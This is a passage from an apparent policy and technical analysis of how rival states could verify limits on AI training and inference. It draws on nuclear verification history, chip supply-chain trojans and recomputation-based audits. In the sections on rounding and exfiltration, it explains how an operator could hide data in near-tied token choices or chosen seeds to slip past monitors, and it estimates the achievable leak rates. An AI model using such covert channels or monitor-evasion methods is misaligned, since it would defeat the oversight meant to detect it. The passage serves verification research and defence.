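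Neither number came from seismology. Suppose, for illustration, that instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of which was a secret test, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would find the test 6% of the time, and seven would 14% of the time. By the deterrence condition, three would be enough only if exposure harmed Moscow about 17 times as much as the test benefited it, and seven only if it did about 7 times as much harm. A seismologist could supply the percentages, but governments had to judge the harms and benefits and decide how much risk to accept.

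Opponents of a nuclear test ban could also use real technical doubts selectively. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles its seismic signal, but how well this would work in practice depended on geology, construction and the other traces it left. Opponents could assume the conditions that best suited a cheat and treat any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters could stress how difficult the method was and what would happen if it failed. Daley expects the same dispute over any limit on AI training. Opponents will ask how small a hidden training run the monitors can detect, and whether the limit is still useful when models can gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without new training. Some of these objections will be sound, and others will be attempts to block the agreement by setting requirements that no one could meet.

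Verification researchers respond by quantifying the doubt. *If you can't trust then verify* gives the rule of thumb that if n random checks all find nothing wrong, B can be 95% sure that less than 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules. That limit is 1% after 300 clean checks and 0.03% after 10,000. If every job used the same amount of computing, those limits would equal the work of 200 and 6 of A's 20,000 chips. Sampling misses unrecorded jobs, and B's government would still have to decide whether it can accept that up to 200 chips' worth of work might break the rules.

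Panda and McKeon advise governments to avoid planning around the worst case. Daley proposes making exaggeration harder through tests with agreed assumptions, disclosed funding and independent replication. The organisers would publish the margins of error but keep the most useful evasion methods secret. Scientists can begin this work before politicians agree, as the Group of Scientific Experts did when it spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. For AI, they would have to work much faster. Such tests could discredit a claim that some method of evasion is cheap and easy, but a senator could still refuse to accept a 1% risk.

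### A state that expects to stay ahead

Daley's agreement makes sense only if both sides want to avoid surprises. A state that expects a lasting and decisive lead has less reason to join, because monitoring would warn its rival in time to react. Put simply, the leader gains from joining when

W > d × V

where W is the value to the leader of being warned about its rival, V is the value of permanent dominance, and d is how much the rival's early warning reduces the leader's chance of achieving it. If W is 20 and V is 1,000, the leader would refuse as soon as monitoring lowered its chance by more than two percentage points. Better monitors might even make the leader less willing, since an earlier warning helps the follower more.

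American officials disagree about the US lead. Stanley said that the US technology sector was ahead and would stay there. Sacks put the lead at "only six to nine months" in June 2026, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The next month, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks, he warned that the US was in danger of losing its lead, as reported in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks treats the narrow gap as a reason to go faster, but it could equally be a reason for mutual monitoring, because a country that may soon be behind would want to know what its rival was building.

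Even a short lead could be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, and how soon followers catch up, would therefore matter more to this objection than any improvement in network taps. Evidence that leads remain short would weaken it. Baker and colleagues add that even a confident leader has a reason to negotiate, because a state that makes only its own systems safe is still exposed to dangerous systems built elsewhere and may have weakened its own industry in the process.

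The country that is behind in AI has the opposite worry. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. Threats might make China more willing to agree, but they would also reinforce its suspicion that American safety proposals are meant to hold it back.

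### Objections from Beijing

That suspicion was plain in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay. He wrote that pacing AI development globally would require cooperation with China, but that the US should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state newspaper Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook", according to the Associated Press. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that some countries use the language of national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology, according to the Russian news site The Insider.

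In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes the most detailed version of this complaint. Dong argues that American institutions write the safety standards for American products, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy. Yet Dong wants more verification and thinks it should come before trust. Dong proposes that outsiders repeat safety tests, that systems keep records that reveal tampering, that cryptography protect the weights, and that rivals design the methods together. The American verification researchers largely agree with Dong on this point.

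A technical test could partly answer the complaint about standards. If Chinese and American teams checked the same jobs, each using equipment it had built itself, and reached the same verdicts, it would be harder to argue that the method favoured one side. Matching verdicts would not show whether the agreed limits were fair, or whether Washington would lift its chip restrictions in return.

Another demand is that the US go first. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the US had shown that safety rules applied equally to its own companies. The US could begin to meet this demand without a treaty by letting outsiders monitor American laboratories under binding rules. So far, Trump has preferred a voluntary arrangement in which companies share certain advanced models with the government before release.

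China's regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Chinese rules do not give independent evaluators ongoing access to laboratories during training, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A treaty that sent foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would therefore ask Beijing to give a rival more access than it now requires laboratories to give China's own independent evaluators.

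## Can rival states trust the same chip?

Inspectors who enter a rival's data centre need electronics that both governments accept. If a chip processes state A's secrets and sends a result to state B, A has to confirm that the chip reveals only the agreed answer to B, and B has to confirm that the answer is true. Arms control specialists call the first check certification and the second authentication, as Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*.

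Petrie and Aarne think an open design and random inspections could satisfy rival states that they can trust the same chip. Cankaya thinks researchers should give such chips very low priority and instead have separate devices check each other. They disagree about whether anyone can show that a finished chip has no hidden function.

### Four chances to alter a chip

Testing shows only how a chip behaves in the cases that someone tests. If a hidden function responded to one particular sequence of 64 bits, trying every sequence at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. Inspectors therefore also want to know who has handled the chip, and several groups of people have the chance to change it before it reaches the data centre:

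- Design. Chip companies license parts of their designs from other firms, and the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* quotes a specialist who sees little openness about how secure those parts are. The makers of commercial security chips also keep their designs secret, so buyers have to take their word, as *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out.
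- Fabrication. Most chip design companies own no factory. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards agency, notes that they rely on foreign manufacturers, especially for the most advanced chips.
- Packaging. A factory mounts the finished silicon in a protective package, sometimes with several pieces side by side. Someone there could substitute a different piece.
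- Delivery. Nvidia's H200 chips for China come from Taiwan but have to pass through the United States, so that Washington can collect a 25% tariff, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). There is no sign that anyone alters them on the way, but a Chinese inspector could not rule it out.

Hardware trojans are malicious changes to a chip. Published research describes some that Cankaya considers nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) is a recent paper on hardware trojans.

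### What inspection can find

Engineers struggle to find even accidental faults in chips. After a chip is made, they can no longer observe or control most of its internal signals (*Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*, 2026). Checking the design before manufacture may take up 80% of the design effort. Even so, according to the report, defective chips reach data centres at least ten times as often as the industry's targets allow.

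Deliberate changes are harder to find, because the attacker can choose ones that the usual tests miss. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) compares the main methods and proposes power measurements as a compromise between cheap tests and laboratory examination:

| Method | What it can detect | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
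| Functional and electrical tests | Many ordinary faults | A careful alteration leaves normal behaviour unchanged |
| Power measurements | Chips with unusual power use | Someone has to examine the suspicious chips further |
| X-ray imaging | Changes to the physical structure | Too slow and expensive for every chip |
| Removing the chip's layers one by one | Changes to the physical structure | Slow, expensive and destroys the chip |

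In this scheme, most chips would pass an automatic power check, people would inspect a small fraction, and a laboratory would fully examine even fewer. A chip altered in a way that did not affect its power use would reach the laboratory only if inspectors also sent some chips there at random.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), written for the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, surveys threats and countermeasures from chip design through manufacturing. Ilhan works at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Ilhan and colleagues found that no single technique gives enough protection, and they recommend combining several and applying the strictest checks to the chips whose corruption would do the most damage. Neutral authorities would carry out the verification, and manufacturers would share production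 data by methods that protect their trade secrets.

Cankaya and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They stress that no single technique is enough against a highly capable adversary, and that a software update can't repair these flaws once the chip is in use. They therefore prefer a design that doesn't need a shared chip. The survey supports their caution, but it does not show that a combination of techniques would fail. A combination would work if at least one technique could detect whatever alteration the attacker chose, but nobody knows every alteration a state can make.

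### Thirty years of work on warheads

Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem since the late 1980s. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. The radiation it emits would help identify it, but a full measurement would also reveal design secrets. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and displays only a result such as "pass" or "fail".

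Some barriers look for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The template approach is faster and can use simpler detectors, but someone has to store the template securely, because it contains secrets too.

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States built one of the earliest barriers, CIVET. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001), in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, describe a custom circuit board built around an Intel 80186, a processor from the 1980s. Inspectors could examine the chip's complete specification, including the pattern of its metal wiring. The device had no operating system, and its only memory was on four removable cards:

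1. The program card held the agreed software. Each side could prepare its own copy from the agreed code and compare the two byte by byte.
2. The security card came from the inspecting side and held a check value for every word of the program. If a word did not match its check value, the device stopped.
3. The template card held the host's secret reference measurement in encrypted form.
4. The working card held the new measurement and lost its contents when the power went off.

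The software could not reveal a hidden circuit in the chips. As a safeguard, Vanier and colleagues suggested choosing parts at random from a large batch and destroying a sample to examine it. American officials used CIVET on warheads and components in exercises and demonstrations, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999).

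Russian weapons specialists then studied the design with Brookhaven. They warned that a cheater could disguise a memory chip as a capacitor, hide a battery to power a transmitter, or mark an object so that it triggered a false result. They proposed measuring the circuits' voltage with the power off to find hidden batteries, and using a metal detector to check everyone who entered. They listed unintended circuits in the computer unit among the design's possible weak points and left them for further work.

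Sandia National Laboratories, which develops American nuclear weapons, took the template approach with TRIS. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two physically identical computers on either side of a steel plate about a centimetre thick. One handled the secret measurement, and the other operated the keypad and display. They communicated by flashes of light through pinholes in the plate, and during a measurement they could exchange only numbered messages from a fixed list. TRIS reduced each measurement to 17 energy bands before comparing it with the template.

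Under earlier treaties, inspectors had brought their own radiation detectors, but the host supplied TRIS because protecting the warhead's design took priority. To help inspectors detect tampering, TRIS had a welded steel case. Each weld has a unique crystal structure, which a scanner could recognise in about ten minutes. Inspectors could also choose a secret number, have TRIS compute a hash of that number and its own software, and compare the result with that of an identical device they trusted. But the processor computed the hash, and a processor with a hidden function might return the correct one anyway.

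TRIS had other weak points. Weber, Strother and colleagues report that an important part of the measuring equipment sat outside the protected case, and that the software check did not cover the data on one chip inside it. A later version moved the measuring equipment into the case.

Kütt and Glaser reviewed these and other projects in 2019. Most aimed for simplicity, but few achieved it. An American system built for joint work with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. Britain and Norway built a simpler device around an 8-bit processor and published its software and circuit diagrams. Yet after thirty years, nobody had demonstrated a barrier that a host would allow near its secrets and that gave an inspector high confidence in the result.

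Kütt and Glaser attribute this to distrust of the electronics. Padilla's overview from Sandia, *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, also describes an electronic barrier that inspectors can authenticate as the central problem. Politics may have contributed. Seager (2007) reports in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* that Sandia had built a related device for the planned START III treaty. The United States and Russia never concluded that treaty, and without a treaty that required a barrier, neither government had to decide how much doubt it could tolerate.

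The joint work showed that American and Russian specialists could examine the same device and discuss its weaknesses. It also produced techniques that AI verification could reuse, such as separated processors and very short outputs. But the nuclear devices only had to compare a few numbers. A chip that checks AI workloads has to handle far more data with far more complex circuits, which gives an attacker more places to hide something.

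### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The regulator cited China's cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws and demanded supporting documents.

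Nvidia replied within a week that its chips contained no back doors, kill switches or spyware, according to Huang's *Nvidia Reiterates Its Chips Don’t Have Back Doors*. It added that secret back doors are dangerous whatever their purpose, because hackers could exploit them too. The denial may well be true, but Nvidia's statement could not prove it, nor could Beijing disprove it by citing proposals in Congress. China had asked for the kind of evidence that the nuclear laboratories never provided.

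China's later decisions are harder to interpret. After President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, Beijing restricted imports to special cases such as university research. Experts suggested its motives may have included security concerns, support for Chinese chipmakers and bargaining with Washington, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). By late 2026 American chipmakers had approval to sell about 880,000 chips of this class to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). But The Business Times reports that Nvidia was selling few H200s, partly because Beijing was slow to approve purchases.

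Washington and Nvidia have since given Beijing more reason for suspicion. Martin reports that when Nvidia made its tracking tool compulsory for some foreign cloud companies in November 2026, it also announced a new team for national security and global intelligence. The tool isn't a back door, because customers knowingly install the software, but the requirement shows that Nvidia will help enforce American policy after it has sold a chip.

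Chinese companies still use Nvidia's best chips when they can get them, and an analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) says they train their models on them despite export controls. They evidently accept some risk of spying or shutdown in return for computing power. A government deciding whether to let a chip verify its treaty compliance would get no such benefit, so the companies' choices are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. Beijing may also have less reason to compromise as Chinese chips improve. Huawei expects its next AI chip in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule.

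### Making a shared chip easier to trust

Supporters of shared chips would make the chip that does the checking much simpler than an H200, so neither state would have to trust something that complex. Several of their proposals also aim to make the checking chip easier to inspect.

Publishing the design would let both states search it for hidden functions. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open guarantee processor, the small checking chip in their scheme, would take 10 to 40 person-years. A published design would not show whether the factory followed it, but Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a technical article on secure processors, expresses optimism that existing research could be combined into a supply chain that outsiders can verify.

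Rival states can guard against tampering at the factory by destroying a random selection of the chips they order. Suppose A and B order ten identical chips, install one at random and take the other nine apart. If the manufacturer altered one chip, there is a 90% chance that the inspectors will destroy it. If it altered more than one, they are certain to destroy at least one of them. This works well for a small auditing room, but it depends entirely on the inspectors being able to recognise an altered chip. Destroying more chips does not help if their instruments cannot detect the alteration.

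Several suppliers could each provide a processor, with the majority deciding the result. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least two are corrupt, and could together falsify the result, is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

This is much better for B than relying on one supplier. But all three processors have access to A's secrets, and one corrupt chip might be enough to leak them. The chance of at least one corrupt supplier is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Adding suppliers therefore helps protect B from false results but increases the risk that A's secrets leak, unless A also controls everything that leaves the room. Petrie and Aarne add that one bad processor could sabotage the AI chip. Suppliers may also fail together if they use the same factory or answer to the same government.

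Another possibility is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. The manufacturer doesn't know what the circuits will do, which makes an alteration harder to plan. Petrie and Aarne add that an FPGA's regular structure may make it easier to inspect. Cankaya notes that specially secured versions are already used in air defence networks, but there only one side has to trust them. Kütt and Glaser point out that FPGA systems often contain additional controllers and secret built-in software, so part of the trust problem remains.

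Kütt and Glaser's own proposal is to use old chips. They built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and hobbyists have mapped every one. Nobody in the 1970s could have planned a hidden function to defeat a warhead inspection that no one had yet designed. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes and compares 12 energy bands with a template using

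χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the new count in band i and Tᵢ is the count in the template. A large χ² means that the objects differ. In 150 measurements of each, the device clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added. It needed two or three minutes for each measurement. Kütt and Glaser used laboratory sources, not warheads, and still wanted to confirm with X-rays or proof of age that the old chips were genuine.

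A 6502 is too slow to monitor an AI cluster. It handles at most about a million bytes a second, while the traffic from A's 20,000 chips could reach ten billion bytes a second. Reading each byte once would take about 10,000 of these processors, and hashing the data would take many more. An old chip might still control the last step of an audit, where it would only compare a few short verdicts and release one.

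Other nuclear researchers have tried to avoid trusted electronics. A group led by the physicist Areg Danagoulian proposed protecting the warhead's secrets by physical means because, as he says in I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing*, "you can't hack physics". Cankaya's use of joined glass fibres follows similar reasoning, though it does not remove the need for processors.

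Even a domestically made processor carries some risk. A specialist quoted by Semiconductor Engineering warns that foreign spies could recruit workers in a domestic factory. Cankaya's system would limit the damage by having rival states' devices check each other, but a state whose own device was compromised could still accept a false result.

### What would settle the matter

Cankaya would trust a foreign program if someone proved mathematically that it does what it should. Cankaya would not trust a foreign processor, even after inspection, because a proof about a design doesn't show that the factory followed it. To change this view, supporters of shared chips would need an inspection method that reliably finds alterations in finished chips. Petrie and Aarne would have outsiders attack and audit their processor before anyone relied on it.

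A blind trial could test both positions. A Chinese team would secretly alter some of the chips in a batch of simple, open-design processors, and an American team would try to identify them. The teams would then swap roles. If the inspectors repeatedly missed altered chips, the case for a shared chip would be much weaker, since real attackers would have more time and money. If they found every one, Cankaya's blanket rule would be harder to defend. But neither state would want to reveal its best methods in a trial, so a perfect score would not rule out a better attack.

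Governments would therefore have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept, as they already do for their own equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* quotes a congressional committee on the Pentagon's "quantifiable assurance" strategy, which uses data from commercial chip factories to measure how well they protect their products. A rival would need similar access to those factories, which the owners may refuse.

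States should also accept less doubt about a shared chip than about a single audit. A state that cheats on its declarations risks exposure in every new audit, but a hidden function that inspectors miss can stay in place for years, and further inspections of the same kind may never find it. Cankaya and colleagues see some value in transparent chips as an additional safeguard, but they object to making an agreement depend on such chips.

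## Can a declared workload be checked by running it again?

Auditors need a way to tell whether a record is true, whichever chips the two states accept. Most of the designs rely on recomputation, which means running a declared job again and comparing the result with the recorded one. This comparison is difficult because honest reruns of AI models often give slightly different results.

### Why honest reruns differ

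Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). A different order can change the result slightly. In tests on software that converts text into lists of numbers, *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that changing the batch size shifted the values by about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit precision.

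Such differences can change the words a language model produces. A model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a score. If the top two scores are nearly tied, rounding can change which is higher, and the rest of the answer then differs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked the token with the highest score.

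B would constantly accuse A if it treated every difference as cheating, but if it ignored small differences, A could use them to send hidden messages. Whenever two tokens were nearly tied, A's software could choose the first to signal a 0 and the second to signal a 1. The customer would see a normal answer and B's network tap would record normal traffic, but an outside accomplice who knew the scheme could read the message.

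### Telling rounding from cheating

Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that measures how suspicious a difference is. Most AI services choose tokens partly at random, by adding a random number to each score and picking the highest total. The random numbers all follow from a seed, the starting value of the random number generator, so B can reproduce them if A records the seed. For each token i, B computes

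zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, gᵢ is the random number and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. B then subtracts the total for the token A recorded from the highest total. The gap is zero if A's token is the one B would have chosen, and small if rounding swapped two near-equals. It is often large if A used another model or altered the text. B doesn't have to write the answer again. It can feed the whole recorded text through the model in one pass, which handles tokens three to five times as fast as writing them.

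The researchers tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each set-up. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. When they swapped in a compressed version of the model, which stored each number in 4 bits instead of 16, the test could tell the two apart almost perfectly with only 300 tokens. Detecting compression of just the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest model, the standard version of the test missed a small increase in sampling temperature when the honest runs came from different types of chip. It detected the change when the checking computer had the same hardware and software as the original.

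A second test compares a few compressed numbers from inside the model and can detect the 4-bit version from two tokens. But A has to save those numbers while the model runs, and they show only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. A could write any text, run the declared model over it and save numbers that would pass the test.

### How much could A hide?

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much information could still get through if an intruder hacked an AI company's server and smuggled out the model's weights inside ordinary answers. Under a treaty, A would be in the intruder's position and might want to smuggle out the results of undeclared jobs.

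If the test accepts k tokens at a position in the text, the sender can convey at most log₂ k bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions. If two tokens were acceptable at each of these, the sender could convey an average of 0.02 × log₂ 2, or 0.02 bits per token.

The limit measured with the full detector was less strict. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the detector held hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic while flagging fewer than 1% of honest tokens. A thief who could otherwise extract a one-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days. This assumes the thief can't predict which answers will be checked, can't alter the logs and has no other way to get the model out of the building.

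A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is just under 0.1 bits. This sounds negligible, but large sites produce a great many tokens. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, with 0.1 hidden bits in each token, the leak would be

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000 bits per second

or 40 Mbit/s, roughly the speed of a home internet connection. A's 20,000 chips could leak a tenth as much, about 43 gigabytes a day, and a secretly trained model of one terabyte would be out of the building in just over three weeks.

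A would have to hide data in nearly every answer to reach that speed, which would leave a statistical trace. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, looked for this trace in four models. Honest reruns differed on only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, but 41% to 87% of complete answers contained at least one difference. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that nearly every honest series of 250 answers set off an alarm triggered by a single token in the most suspicious category.

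Their own test gathers evidence slowly. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after each answer by

1 + λ × (A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a disagreement where the top two tokens were not close, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of the share of honest answers that contain such a disagreement, and λ sets how strongly each answer counts. An answer with such a disagreement raises the score, and any other answer lowers it. The test averages seven of these scores, each using a different definition of "close", and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. The chance that honest traffic ever triggers the alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

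The test caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers. Those attackers hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. Because A runs the servers, it would know the seeds and could restrict its messages to the closest ties, where honest disagreements are also most common. Against attackers like this, the test caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one model but failed to catch one of 0.030 bits from another within 250 answers. At 0.030 bits, A's cluster could still send out about 13 gigabytes a day. A would also have a reason to make its honest traffic as noisy as possible while B was measuring the normal rate.

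*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* bases a monitoring system on this kind of accounting. A would have to show that randomly chosen outputs are what a permitted computation would probably have produced from the recorded inputs. The more accurately such a computation predicts each token, the less room there is for hidden results.

### Getting exactly the same numbers

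Exact prediction would leave no room in the rounding. One way to achieve it is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes software that does this and gives identical results on different Nvidia chips. On an A100 chip, a one-billion-parameter model took 58% longer to run and 67% longer to train with this software, and an eight-billion-parameter model took 98% longer to run. The software also works only at 32-bit precision and on one chip at a time, whereas developers usually run large models at lower precision on many chips. A is unlikely to accept such a slowdown across 20,000 chips.

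In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya shows that A may not have to change its software. Cankaya ran standard programs on rented Nvidia chips and found that repeated runs matched to the last bit when the conditions stayed the same. Ten runs on each of seven chip models showed no variation, and different cards of the same model gave the same results. The apparent randomness came from changes in conditions, especially the batch size. The only exception was software that lets different parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which Cankaya found only in certain routines for compressed models.

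B can therefore reproduce A's numbers if A avoids such routines and records five things:

1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights of the model, in the compressed form A used
3. how A divided the model among its chips
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom code
5. the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. *Signed but Steerable* also found that repeated runs were identical, but with one compression method, the results shifted by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. A would have to record whole batches for software that uses such a method.

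B might not have the same type of chip as A, so Cankaya wrote a program that imitates an Nvidia chip's rounding on an ordinary processor. The program reproduced a complete pass through a model with four billion parameters. In a separate test of one of the model's most complex components, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The program failed on some short inputs, where the H100 chip switches to a secret Nvidia routine. It doesn't yet cover other manufacturers' chips or the "mixture of experts" design that most leading models use, although Cankaya expects that design to need no new kind of arithmetic.

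With exact recomputation, a record either passes or fails. A could commit to a hash of a few numbers from the end of each calculation, and B would recompute the hash. This could reveal an undeclared request that A had processed alongside the declared ones, because the extra request would usually change the rounding. Approximate tests miss this: when Cankaya reran jobs on a different type of chip without imitating the original chip's rounding, a false batch size made no more difference than the change of chip did. But A could defeat the exact check with software that gives the same result at every batch size, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4 model does. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on the batch size.

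Exact recomputation would eliminate the 40 Mbit/s leak, because A could no longer pass off a chosen token as a rounding error. A might still send messages through its choice of seeds, by generating an answer several times with different seeds and sending whichever version carried the right bits. This would take computing time, since each additional bit doubles the expected number of attempts, but B could prevent it entirely only with seeds that A could not choose. Radio signals and other covert channels would also remain.

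### How many records to check

B would rerun only a random sample of the records. If a share p of all records is false, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all true is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one record in 1,000 is false, the chance that 3,000 random checks find at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, this chance barely depends on the total number of records, so B needs no more checks for 200,000 chips than for 20,000.

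This keeps the amount of computation small. Cankaya considers 3,200 typical exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Three high-end server processors could do the basic arithmetic in a day. Imitating a chip's rounding would take at least ten times as much computation, so B would need 30 or more processors.

The 95% figure assumes that B chooses at random, after A has committed to the records. If A can predict or influence the choice, it can keep its false records out of the sample.

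The calculation also assumes a perfect test. If the test recognised only half of the false records, the chance of catching A would fall to 1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰, or 78%. False alarms could be a worse problem. If B demanded an exact match but couldn't reproduce A's rounding, it would raise about 1,200 to 2,600 false alarms in 3,000 honest answers, based on the disagreement rates that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured. Avoiding these false alarms is the strongest practical reason to record the five conditions.

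Finally, the formula treats all records as equally important. A site that handles 100 million requests a day could process 10,000 forbidden ones with only 0.01% of its records being false. A day's 3,000 checks would then have only a 26% chance of finding one. If A did this for ten days, the chance would rise to 95%, but a single important forbidden request would almost certainly be missed. B could check suspicious categories more often, but it would have to rely on A's labels to identify them.

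### Using a fast chip that B doesn't trust

As described earlier, B can rerun jobs on a fast AI chip it doesn't trust if a small trusted computer withholds the answer that A recorded, so that a corrupt chip can't repeat it. But the fast method of checking feeds the complete recorded text through the model, which gives the chip the words it is supposed to verify. The chip could then falsely report that the model would have chosen each of them. To prevent this, B could have the chip write the answer from the beginning, which is slower, or withhold the internal numbers that A committed to and compare them with the chip's. Cankaya uses the comparison of internal numbers as an example.

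Withholding the answer doesn't stop a rigged chip from returning a wrong result and making an honest record look false. B could repeat any failed check on a chip from another supplier. It could also rerun a few jobs on ordinary processors from its own factories, using a program like Cankaya's.

A design called TrustGuard shows how small the trusted part can be. A simple device called a sentry repeats a processor's arithmetic and releases the output only if the results agree. According to Cankaya, its developers built a prototype from 3,543 lines of hardware code, but the prototype checked an ordinary processor, not an AI chip running a large model.

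### Proofs instead of reruns

Zero-knowledge proofs, the possible alternative to the auditing environment, start from a public calculation C that A and B agree on, such as the steps of a particular type of model. A wants to show that

C(x, w) = y

where x and y are public and w contains A's secrets, such as the weights. A's computers produce a mathematical proof that A knows some w for which the equation holds. B can check the proof but learns nothing more about w. The public values x and y could be hashes of the request and the answer, so that the text itself stays private too.

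Arun and colleagues estimate that such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues treat the 803 seconds as the time per token, so a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove. Cankaya treats it as the time for a pass over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya's figure is the relevant one for an audit, because the answer is already complete and one pass can cover all of it.

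On that basis, 3,000 proofs would take one chip about 28 days. Finishing them in one day would take about 28 chips, or about 0.14% of A's cluster, so zero-knowledge proofs look much more practical for sampling than for checking everything. Proofs for larger models would take longer, though Cankaya reports that zkLLM's proving time grows more slowly than model size.

Newer systems have not all been faster. Karvonen and colleagues report that a 2025 system that can handle many kinds of model needed 2,646 seconds per token for a seven-billion-parameter model. *NanoZK* (2026) builds its proof one layer of the model at a time. Its proofs don't depend on anyone having set up the system honestly in advance, but a quantum computer might be able to forge them.

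Precision is another obstacle, because zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers and AI chips work with rounded fractions. The proof therefore covers a close copy of A's calculation, leaving small differences in the result that exact recomputation would eliminate. A proof could include every rounding step of the original chip, but Cankaya calls this an open and intricate problem and asks how much overhead it would add. Most proof systems also reveal the model's structure, which A may consider secret.

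### What a workload was for

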